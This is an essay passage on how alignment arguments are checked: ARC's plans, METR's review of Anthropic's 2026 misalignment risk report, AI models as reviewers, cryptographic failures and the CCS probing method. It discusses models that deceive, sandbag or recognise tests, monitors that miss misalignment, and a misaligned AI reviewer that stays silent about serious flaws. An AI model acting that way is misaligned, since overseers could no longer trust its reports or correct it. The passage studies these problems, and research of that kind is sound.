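ARC's researchers say that the concrete goal has helped. Neyman, the lead author of *Competing with sampling*, wrote that ARC was making faster progress in 2025 than at any time since he first interned there in 2022. Before it had this goal, ARC had no benchmark for deciding whether a method was good enough. Its researchers described cumulant propagation in 2022 but judged it inadequate as a general estimator. They say they found the details that made it work well on random networks only because they were trying to beat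 sampling. These are ARC's own accounts, but others can check the comparison with sampling.

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Mike Winer (2026) writes that ARC can now hand separate problems to academics who know particular kinds of computation. Winer also describes how much of the plan is missing.

| What ARC's plan needs | Where it stood in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Estimators that match sampling | Working for some cases, including wide random networks |
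| A way to find the structure that training adds | No non-trivial case that ARC fully understands |
| A way to handle real-world data | Little concrete work, but clearer technical questions |
| A definition of good behaviour to train towards | Very little recent work |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection (optional) | No mathematically precise conjecture |

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is the part closest to the SmartVault. It is meant to distinguish a camera that shows a diamond because the diamond is there from a hacked one. Winer writes, "I can't even begin to articulate how MAD would work", and doubts that anyone else at ARC can spell it out. Some colleagues remain optimistic, but the idea is mostly on hold.

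The main drawback of replacing failure stories with testable conjectures is that the conjectures can be further from the question of deception. The random-network result is easier to test than a story about a robber and a hacked camera, but the story is directly about whether an AI would deceive its owner. A random network has learned nothing, so it has no deception to detect. ARC could improve its estimates for such networks for years without finding out whether it can detect deception in a trained one. Real improvements in its score could then be a new kind of fake progress, because they would not make the problem that matters any easier.

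Cryptography gives a reason to think that trained networks might be much harder. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code except what it outputs. If a network's weights hid its workings this well, nobody could feasibly discover them by studying the finished network. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each new structure as it forms.

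In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano divides the plan into two bets. He thinks the first, that every computational pattern has a good explanation, is very likely to be true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the pattern. He calls ARC's work a "specific and falsifiable technical bet" and thinks that, if it fails, there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months. An important test is whether researchers can explain even a small example of learned structure. Winer says that good toy examples would be a huge win, and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

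## Adversarial written review and how many errors reviewers find

A program can score ARC's estimators, but most alignment arguments are still prose, so somebody has to read them to find the mistakes. Forms of written criticism differ in who chooses the critic, what the critic sees, and whether the author has to answer.

| Form | Who chooses the critic | What the critic sees | Must the author answer? |
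|---|---|---|---|
| Open comment thread | Critics choose themselves | The published post | No |
| Commissioned review | The author or a funder | The whole draft | No, but authors often reply in public |
| Yearly review on LessWrong | Members volunteer | The post and what has happened since | No |
| Peer review | An editor or conference chair | The manuscript | Yes, or the paper may not appear |
| Outside review of a company's safety case | Usually the company | Whatever the company shares | No |

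Shah asked in an open thread what makes a failure story plausible, and the warning about correlated evidence in debate also began as a forum post. Such threads are quick, but critics choose the arguments that interest them. A dull argument with a serious flaw may get no comments, and readers then can't tell it from an argument that nobody could fault. LessWrong, a forum where much alignment theory first appears, asks its members each year to reassess older posts. By then they know which ideas turned out to be useful, but anyone who built on a flawed post has already wasted time.

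### Twelve reviews of one argument

In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, drafted a report called *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to criticize it and published twelve of the reviews, some with Carlsmith's replies. The reviewers included Nanda, Soares, Thorstad and two people who stayed anonymous. An economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public.

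Carlsmith had broken the argument into premises, and the reviewers gave a probability for each one, so readers could see which premise a critic rejected. Soares gave 85% to the premise about when powerful systems would arrive and 95% to each of two further steps, which he had partly redefined. Their product is about 77%, but he put the overall risk higher than that.

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's 'Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?'*, also objected to the structure of the argument. Carlsmith listed several things that must all happen for a catastrophe to occur, but Soares thought it more natural to list the things that must all go right for humanity to survive. This choice can change the estimate a lot. In an invented example, if catastrophe requires six steps, each with an 80% chance, its probability is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. If survival requires six such steps instead, the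 probability of catastrophe is about 74%.

Another reviewer similarly objected that the framing could push Carlsmith, the reviewers and the readers towards low estimates. Neither objection is about a false sentence, so checking each premise separately would not have raised them. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate prediction, to assess the report. They answered nearly the same survey as the earlier reviewers, plus a question about the "multiple stage fallacy", the worry that splitting an event into many steps makes it look too unlikely.

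These reviews gave readers a good account of the disagreement but could not settle it, because only the catastrophe, or its absence, would show whose probabilities were right.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A safety case is a written argument that an AI system is safe enough for a particular use. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a 186-page risk report that included such an argument about misalignment. As of July 15, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the previous rating was "very low".

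In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rests the rating on eight claims. Put briefly, they are:

1. The models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about would do little harm.
3. A model with severe misalignment in most situations, which nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
4. Unnoticed misalignment that appears only in some situations would do little expected harm.
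5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
6. Safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent one from the kind in claim 3.
7. Anthropic has considered the important ways a catastrophe could happen.
8. The risk that someone deliberately builds in misalignment is low.

Anthropic also listed ways the argument could fail. For instance, its models might recognise tests more often than it believes, or their abilities might change suddenly with scale.

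METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

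The reviewers therefore accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the support for it. This matters for the next model because an argument from good alignment or strong safeguards might still hold for a more capable system, but an argument from limited capabilities gets weaker as capabilities improve.

METR (2026) had already raised this doubt about detection in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement was about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, which is the chance that the tests would notice a misaligned model. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and that an aligned model always passes. If the tests catch 90% of misaligned models, a pass lowers the chance to about 1%. If they catch 30%, a pass lowers it only to about 7%. A reader who knows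 only that the model passed cannot tell which of these is the case.

### Evidence that the public could not see

The October reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but removed nothing. The reviewers made small changes in response to Anthropic's feedback without altering their conclusions.

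The reviewers read an internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally careful critic who had only the public report would have been too optimistic about the monitoring and would have had no way of knowing it.

METR's access has grown since its first review of this kind. Anthropic's first report on sabotage, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a practice run and was published with an internal review and one by METR. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw the drafts with and without redactions, obtained further evidence, and interviewed staff. It agreed that the risk was very low. According to Akinai (2026, in Japanese),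 in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and a place to work.

More access did not mean that the public saw more. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and to say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. It also described that evidence in general terms and warned that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

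In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) gives an example of how the public and private versions differ. He writes that in its public report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by a large factor, but less than 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate about the central estimate but left out how close it was to 2.

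METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. This mattered because Anthropic uses such thresholds to decide when a risk needs more attention.

Outside review can also change what a company writes. During the pilot, METR and Anthropic each revised their documents. In the spring of 2026, METR reviewed two versions of the sabotage report and published an account of how its review had changed. Anthropic had claimed in February that the risk from AI automating research was very low. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

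But a reviewer who relies on a company's documents can easily miss problems the company has not noticed. The August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automatic filter) that Anthropic used against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic had not known about the gap earlier, so a critic would have had to test the filter to find it.

A commenter on the 2025 pilot thought Anthropic had handled the process well, but also worried that a company facing a serious risk might choose a lenient reviewer. The risk was low at the time of the pilot, so nobody was under much pressure. METR's willingness to disagree is some evidence against leniency so far, but it is little evidence about whom another company would choose.

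### How many flaws reviewers miss

A published review lists the flaws the reviewers found, but measuring how many they missed requires knowing how many there were. One way is to plant errors in a document before sending it out and count how many the reviewers report. In a safety case, an evaluator might exaggerate a monitoring result, delete a condition from a claim, or count the same piece of evidence twice.

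The count has to include false alarms, because a reviewer who objected to every paragraph would find every planted error. Suppose a paper has ten planted errors and a reviewer raises eight objections, three of them to planted errors. The reviewer has found 30% of the planted errors. Someone must then check which of the other five objections are mistaken and which point to real flaws that the original authors overlooked.

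Adding reviewers helps only if they notice different flaws. In this invented example, each reviewer finds 30% of the flaws on average. In the middle column, each reviewer has an independent 30% chance of spotting each flaw. In the last column, each has a 60% chance of spotting each flaw in the same half and no chance of spotting the rest.

| Number of reviewers | Flaws found if all are equally visible | Flaws found if half are invisible to everyone |
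|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |

One reviewer's score is not enough to tell the two cases apart. Entrants to the ELK contest, who shared one setup, may have been closer to the case in the last column.

Two independent reviewers also allow a rough estimate without any planted errors. Biologists count fish in a similar way, by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one reviewer finds a flaws, the other finds b, and m flaws appear on both lists, the estimated total is

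total ≈ a × b / m

If each reviewer finds 12 flaws and 5 are on both lists, the estimated total is about 29. Together the reviewers found 19, so an estimated 10 remain. This estimate is too low if some flaws are much harder to see than others. For example, a document might contain 20 easy flaws, which each reviewer has a 50% chance of finding, and 40 hard ones, which each has a 5% chance of finding. On average, the reviewers would get almost exactly the same counts, but about 41 flaws would remain.

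Planted errors are also limited to mistakes somebody has already thought of, and the most dangerous mistakes in alignment theory may be of kinds nobody has thought of yet. A test designer in 2018 could not have planted an obfuscated argument in a debate, because researchers only learned how easily people could construct one by watching them do it. A high score on planted errors would therefore show that reviewers are careful, but not that they would recognise an unfamiliar kind of failure.

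### AI systems as reviewers

AI systems are attractive reviewers because they can read long documents quickly. In Anthropic's August report, Claude, the company's own AI model, reviews the misalignment argument. Claude is an unusual choice of critic because the argument is about whether models like it are misaligned.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why Claude's approval should count for little. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the reviewing model is misaligned, that a misaligned model always approves the argument, and that an honest one approves it 70% of the time. If the model approves, the chance that it is misaligned rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7), or about 14%, because an honest model would sometimes have objected.

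A model's objection is more useful than its verdict, because people can check the objection without trusting the model. If Claude points out that two pieces of evidence come from the same test, a reader can look at the test. A misaligned model could still raise harmless objections and keep quiet about the serious ones, so the absence of a criticism means little. Such a model is safer as a breaker, whose objections people examine one at a time, than as a judge whose verdict they accept.

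Ten AI reviewers may find few more errors than one if they are copies of the same model, or closely related models, and have the same blind spots. Models from different companies might share fewer blind spots, but they could still make similar mistakes if they were trained on much the same text.

### Judging theory written by AI

AI may soon produce alignment theory as well as review it. In an essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith asks how people would know whether the results were good, and divides research into three kinds.

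In some fields, researchers have a number to improve, such as how well a model predicts text. Most sciences have no such number, but experiments and formal methods show researchers when they are wrong. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy and futurism, people can only think and argue about a claim, and they never get to see the answer. He thinks their record of judging such work looks weak, because disagreements last much longer than in the experimental sciences.

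Much of alignment theory falls into the last group. His examples include the 2018 proposal for AI safety via debate, Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on technical safety, and the writing of safety cases. Experiments can later test some of these ideas, as they did with debate, but people often have to decide whether to rely on an idea before it has been tested.

Judging a person's research is easier than judging an AI's, partly because readers can usually assume that a colleague is trying to find the truth. An AI trained on human approval may instead write what its readers like to hear, and readers have less evidence about its motives. Researchers also disagree about which existing alignment work is good, so it is unclear whose standard an AI should be trained to meet.

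Carlsmith is still fairly hopeful. He suggests automating experimental alignment research first, because people can check it better, and then using the AI researchers to improve methods of judging the rest. They could run many experiments on debate and on ways of breaking a hard question into parts. He is cautiously optimistic that building an AI that does alignment research as well as top human experts will not itself require major conceptual advances. He also thinks that current models are already decent at philosophy, and notes that people can criticise an argument without waiting for a laboratory result. But he accepts that these ways of judging research may not go very far. A large team of untrained people could divide a paper on string theory into small pieces and still be unable to tell whether it was right.

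Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is more confident that AI can take over much of this work. One reader of his writing on the subject objected that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas one model doing most of the research would repeat its own mistakes everywhere. The whole process involves small judgements, such as what to plot or which result looks interesting, so nobody could check them separately.

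Leike agreed that shared errors are a real worry. He expects a period in which AI does more and more of the research while people still evaluate the important results, so they could notice the errors and tell the models to avoid them. He thinks most of the small judgements don't matter much. He said developers can bring models to human level by collecting examples from alignment researchers, so the models need not go far beyond what people can already judge. He acknowledged that getting models to do better on tasks without clear answers is one of the weakest points in the plan, and that there has been little progress on it.

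His reply works best for experimental research, where a person who doubts a result can rerun the experiment. For a new theory of agency or a safety case, evaluating the important results means reading and arguing, which is the ability that Carlsmith doubts. Models may also become harder to judge as they improve. The same reader expects a model that has produced many papers' worth of work in a week to develop instincts about promising ideas that it cannot explain, as experienced scientists do. People would have to follow those instincts without understanding them, or give up much of the speed. Leike says it is not yet clear how to go far beyond human level and would leave that question to the automated researchers, so the hardest judgements would fall to the systems whose work people were trying to judge.

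## What the record of cryptography and mathematics shows about surviving attack

Cryptographers design methods for keeping messages secret and proving who sent them. They often find out how many flaws they missed, whereas reviewers of alignment arguments seldom do. Critics have broken some cryptographic methods long after experts had accepted them.

### Why cryptography is the closest comparison

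Cryptographers publish schemes and other researchers try to break them, as in builder-breaker reasoning. Ordinary use gives little evidence of security, because a breakable cipher encrypts and decrypts messages as well as a sound one. Designers also have to assume that an intelligent opponent will search for any gap, as theorists fear a misaligned AI would.

Many cryptographic schemes come with a proof, which usually shows that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time. Some of these schemes have still failed, either because the proof had a false step, an unmet assumption or the wrong conclusion, or because the mathematical problem was easier than experts believed.

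### How long flaws stayed hidden

OAEP, which Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway introduced in 1994, is a method for turning a trapdoor permutation into a secure encryption scheme. A trapdoor permutation is a function that anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret key can reverse. RSA is the best-known example. Bellare and Rogaway's proof was the main reason to believe that OAEP was safe even against attackers who can get encrypted messages of their choice decrypted.

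About six years later, Shoup found a gap in OAEP's security proof and, in *OAEP Reconsidered*, proved that nobody could fill it for trapdoor permutations in general. But Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues (2000) soon gave a new proof that covers OAEP with RSA, in *RSA-OAEP is Secure under the RSA Assumption*. The old proof was wrong, but RSA-OAEP, the scheme most people cared about, was fine, so anyone who had abandoned it because of the gap would have done so unnecessarily.

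Faulty proofs may be common. The cryptographer JP Aumasson asked language models to look for bugs in the security proofs of papers from EUROCRYPT 2026, a leading conference. *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) reports that the models found problems in most of the proofs, although the results themselves may still be true.

OCB2, a scheme that encrypts a message and lets the recipient detect tampering, failed because its design misused one of its components. According to the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2018), it appeared in 2004 and its designer advertised provable security. It became part of an international standard in 2009. Inoue and Minematsu (2018), in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, showed that an attacker who obtains the encryption of a single, almost entirely known message can forge another message that the recipient will accept as genuine. Inoue, Iwata and colleagues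 (2019), in a longer *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, extended the attacks to the secrecy of messages.

OCB2 contains a component that is secure only under certain technical restrictions, which OCB2 does not always meet. The theorem about the component was true but did not apply to OCB2. A proof checker such as Lean would have required a proof that the restrictions held each time OCB2 used the component. Human readers missed the problem for 14 years, and the proof may have made them less likely to look. Inoue and Minematsu note that, because of its proofs, people widely believed OCB2 was secure.

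Aumasson's example of a theorem about the wrong property comes from VSH, a hash function that turns a file into a short fingerprint. Its designers proved that nobody could feasibly find two files with the same fingerprint. The proof was correct, but an attacker could still start with a fingerprint and find a matching file.

SIKE, a method for two people to agree on a secret key, was designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, but the problem it rested on turned out to be easy. It is based on a 2011 method by David Jao and Luca De Feo. Castryck and Decru (2023) recount in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* that critics had already found attacks on variants with unusual settings and on careless reuse of keys, but the best attacks on the standard version were too slow to be practical. On 5 July 2022, NIST, the US standards agency, advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its competition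 for quantum-resistant methods.

Less than four weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted an attack that recovers the secret key by exploiting a flaw that had been there for 11 years. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *SIKE Broken* (2022), the attack combines a theorem by the mathematician Ernst Kani with extra information that the two people exchange openly. It breaks the lowest official security level in about an hour on one processor core.

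Recent searches by AI suggest that designers often make mistakes when they build a scheme on a sound assumption. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to look for attacks and then reviewed their findings. Eight published constructions failed, and each time the fault was one level above the underlying assumption. One was a commitment scheme, which should work like a sealed envelope, but this one could be opened to show any message. Three other targets yielded no attack.

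### A cipher that has lasted

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US government adopted in 2001, is the most widely used cipher of its type. It scrambles data in repeated rounds, ten in the version with a 128-bit key. Cryptographers test it by attacking versions with fewer rounds, which shows how close they are to breaking the full cipher.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a faster attack on seven rounds, which an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, found in July 2026. Aumasson thinks the more important result may be that the model found no stronger attack, and none on the full ten rounds.

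There is no proof that breaking AES would solve some famous hard problem. Aumasson explains that designers of such ciphers remove the mathematical structure that makes such proofs possible, because attackers can exploit it too. He is confident that language models won't break the established ciphers of this kind, partly because people have spent thousands of hours attacking them, mostly without success and so without publishing anything.

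The same project weakened HAWK, a method for signing digital messages that does have a rich mathematical structure. For its main version, HAWK-512, the attack reduces the estimated security from 128 bits to at most 108, making an attacker's work about a million times smaller. Birch (2026) writes in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that HAWK had survived two years of expert review, that the model worked largely alone for about 60 hours, and that HAWK's designers then withdrew it from NIST's process.

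### Assumptions that fell in October 2026

Complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems need, also treat a conjecture's survival as evidence for it. In the 3SUM problem, a computer has to decide whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes time proportional to n². In the all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP), a computer has to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points, and the textbook methods take time proportional to n³. Because decades of work had produced only tiny improvements, theorists adopted the hypotheses that no method could lower either exponent, and used them to argue that many other problems were hard too.

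Bill Gasarch, a computer scientist, wrote down two reasons for believing these hypotheses in about 2024 and published them in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). The first was that many people had tried and failed to find a faster method, which he said was not mathematical evidence but was worth noting. The second was his own opinion. He wished he had a theorem linking 3SUM to a very wide class of problems, as theorists have for P versus NP, but doubted that one was possible.

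*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses on 5 October, lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that depend on a related problem, and the model instead developed the paper's central algorithm with no further human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the result, and Anthropic's model later checked the main theorems in Lean.

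Researchers already knew how to turn both problems into finding certain entries in the product of two long, thin matrices, which are tables of numbers. The full product has N² entries, so standard fast multiplication, which calculates all of them, takes at least N² steps. Calculating only the wanted entries, one at a time, takes even longer.

The new algorithm starts from a fast method, published in 1982, that repeatedly splits a multiplication into smaller ones. It skips the smaller multiplications that don't contribute to any wanted entry. Many wanted entries depend on the same smaller multiplications, so the total work falls below N².

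The ingredients were more than 40 years old. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had unsuccessfully tried similar approaches with other matrix methods. Six weeks after their paper, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gave a different solution to 3SUM that uses simple subtraction tricks and takes about five pages. Experts had missed a short argument, perhaps because so many believed there was nothing to find.

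The practical effect is small. Even ignoring the enormous constant factors, an algorithm with exponent 1.9992 takes half as long as an n² algorithm only when n is about 10³⁷⁶, far more numbers than any computer could store. Engineers could still safely assume that 3SUM takes roughly n² steps, even though the exact hypothesis was false.

Later that month, models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted a third assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, as Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Theorists proposed in 1999 that the time needed to solve it grows exponentially with n. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives one of the algorithms that refuted the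 hypothesis, which Anthropic has formalised in Lean. According to Voss, this algorithm is faster than brute force only when there are more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables.

Gasarch counts three of his four favourite assumptions as refuted. The fourth, the unique games conjecture, turned out to be true. He suggests replacing the 3SUM hypothesis with a weaker one, that no algorithm can get the exponent of the running time below 1.5.

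### What survival is worth

Suppose critics examine 1,000 schemes, of which 100 are sound. In each of five rounds, they have an independent 50% chance of exposing each flawed scheme. About 28 of the 900 flawed schemes (1 in 32) survive all five rounds, along with the 100 sound ones, so a surviving scheme has a 100/128, or about 78%, chance of being sound.

Now suppose a fifth of the flawed schemes have flaws that these critics cannot see. All 180 survive, along with about 23 of the other 720. That leaves about 203 flawed survivors and 100 sound ones, so a survivor has only about a 33% chance of being sound.

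| Rounds survived | Chance of being sound if critics can find every flaw | Chance of being sound if a fifth of flaws are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 16% |
| 5 | 78% | 33% |
| 10 | 99% | 36% |

In the last column, further rounds barely change the figure. It can never pass 36%, however many times the same critics look, because they cannot see the remaining 180 flaws. Survival is still evidence, since it more than triples the original 10%, but most of that increase comes from the first few rounds.

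A different kind of critic helps much more than another round with the same critics. Suppose the schemes have been through five rounds. A sixth round with the same critics would raise the chance that a survivor is sound from 33% to 34%. If the sixth round instead used a new critic with a 50% chance of finding any flaw, including those the earlier critics could not see, the chance would rise to 50%.

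Nobody knows what share of alignment schemes can be broken, and that share is hard to estimate even in cryptography. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, studied the 69 schemes that entered NIST's competition in 2017. Critics broke 20 of them, or 29%, in the first round. An earlier analysis of 15 entries to the competition that produced AES estimated that about a third of such schemes break within a year.

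If a first round of attacks breaks 29% of schemes, the survivors could be mostly sound or mostly flawed. That break rate would result if 42% of the schemes were sound and critics broke half of the flawed ones, in which case 59% of the survivors would be sound. It would also result if only 10% were sound and critics broke about a third of the flawed ones, but then 14% of the survivors would be sound. Only later attacks can show which case is closer to the truth.

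Bernstein warns against judging a selection process too soon, because any process that rejects schemes already known to be broken looks perfect when it makes its choices, as NIST's did when it advanced SIKE. He found that the known failure rates of the schemes that passed NIST's early rounds were strikingly high, and that the true rates could be much higher.

### Critics who think alike

In practice, a flaw that the calculation treats as invisible is invisible only to a particular group of people. Kani's theorem was available to anyone who attacked SIKE, and the 1982 matrix method to anyone who worked on 3SUM, but the people who knew these problems had not applied those tools in the way that worked.

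Counting failed attempts can therefore be misleading. Theorists had shown that 15 to 20 problems are equivalent to 3SUM, so a faster method for one gives a faster method for all. The failures of many researchers on these problems were less independent as evidence than they might have looked to someone who did not know this, and the researchers also shared the belief that nobody would find a faster method. The entrants to ARC's ELK contest may have been in a similar position, since they mostly explored approaches that ARC had already considered.

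AI models can be the new kind of critic, as they were for HAWK and 3SUM, but they can also inherit human blind spots. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) quotes the prompts that Anthropic's researchers used to search for attacks on ciphers, including a complaint that the models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". The researchers had to keep insisting before the model made a serious attempt. An alignment theorist who asks a model whether a scheme is safe should expect the same problem if most of the model's training text describes the scheme as safe, or as hopeless.

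OpenAI's and Anthropic's models independently refuted the exponential time hypothesis within the same month. That is reassuring about the result, but it also suggests that the models have similar strengths, and so perhaps similar weaknesses.

### Where the comparison fails

People can check an attack on a cipher by running it. Sutherland (2022) notes in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* that the attack came with code that solved a $50,000 challenge problem in less than five minutes. Within days, Jao himself confirmed on the NIST forum, in *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (2022), that the result was legitimate. Inoue and Minematsu likewise tested their forgeries against reference code for OCB2.

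Researchers can't test most alignment counterexamples by running them. No one can train the SmartVault's predictor and see whether its reporter becomes a human simulator, so builders and breakers can disagree indefinitely about whether that failure would happen. Cryptographers also agree in advance on what counts as a break. In NIST's competition, an attack succeeded if it took less computation than trying every possible 128-bit AES key. Alignment researchers have no comparable standard for separating safe schemes from unsafe ones.

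Clear verdicts also let cryptographers measure how good a critic is. CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks released in July 2026, measures this for AI models. According to The Hacker News (2026), five models each broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes in its easier tier, and between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes in the harder one.

Cryptography is more like alignment when an attack needs too much computation to run. The new attack on seven rounds of AES does, so researchers had to judge it by reasoning and by testing its parts. The Hacker News reports that two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that one of Anthropic's AI-found attacks was correct. Even so, they were checking a precise claim about a fully specified cipher.

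Critics of alignment schemes can be wrong without anyone being able to show it, so the survival calculation should also include wrongful rejections. Suppose each round wrongly rejects 20% of the remaining sound schemes. After five rounds, only 33 of the original 100 sound schemes remain. If critics can find every flaw, a survivor has a 54% chance of being sound, compared with 78% without wrongful rejections. If critics cannfind a fifth of the flaws, the chance falls from 33% to 14%, slightly above the 10% the schemes started with.

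## Theoretical checks and experiments compared, case by case

Cryptographers can usually settle a dispute about a scheme by running the attack. Alignment researchers can sometimes do something similar, when a question argued on paper has a version small enough to test on a current model. In one such case, a proof corrected an experiment. In others, experiments revealed a failure that theorists had not described, or showed how common a predicted failure was.

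### A proof that corrected an experiment

A solution to ELK would tell people what a model knows even when its answers are false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for this knowledge in a model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally while it processes a text. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses no human labels, so it has no human mistakes to copy. It works as follows:

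1. The researchers write out a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. They run both texts through the model and record the activations.
3. They subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the final word no longer tells the two apart.
4. They fit a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a probability that a text is true. Call this p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text.

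The probe's training minimises

loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. In an invented example, a probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and one that gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25. Burns and colleagues expected that few features inside a language model other than truth would have a low loss.

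Averaged over ten sets of questions and five of the six models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct answers got 83.7%. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS seemed to have found what the model represented as true, even when its answers were wrong.

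Written doubts appeared the same month, when a forum post by Huben suggested that a model able to play many roles might contain many truth-like features. Over the next few months, Fabien Roger built several different probes that all had low loss and high accuracy. Scott Emmons pointed out that a standard statistical method that ignores consistency did about 97 to 98% as well as CCS.

A year after the original paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss cannot single out knowledge. Take any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter q. Let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and let a probe give p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then

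loss = (h + 1 − h − 1)² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

A detector of the letter q therefore gets the same perfect score as a perfect detector of truth. Farquhar and colleagues also proved that, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, one can replace a probe's answers with any others without changing its score.

The theorem shows that such probes exist, but not whether training would find them or whether a formula as simple as the probe could express them. Training might find truth anyway because it is so prominent in a model's activations, as the 2022 results seemed to suggest. To find out, Farquhar and colleagues fitted each kind of probe from 50 random starting points.

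One experiment added the word "Banana" to the end of half of a set of film review prompts and "Shed" to the rest, then looked for a probe that could tell positive reviews from negative ones. Accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many CCS probes separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts perfectly. Another experiment inserted a line giving the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

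A third, less contrived test used a prompt describing an Alice who dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong topic for a text about a company. Nearly half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer about companies and did well on everything else. These probes resemble ARC's human simulator. Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to affect more sophisticated methods too, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many kinds of people, and each set of beliefs is roughly consistent.

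The researchers acknowledged that in the test with Alice's stated opinion, the probe might only have been detecting whether the word "positive" appeared twice. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains the underlying fault more generally. Step 3 removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, and CCS implicitly assumes that the next most prominent difference is truth.

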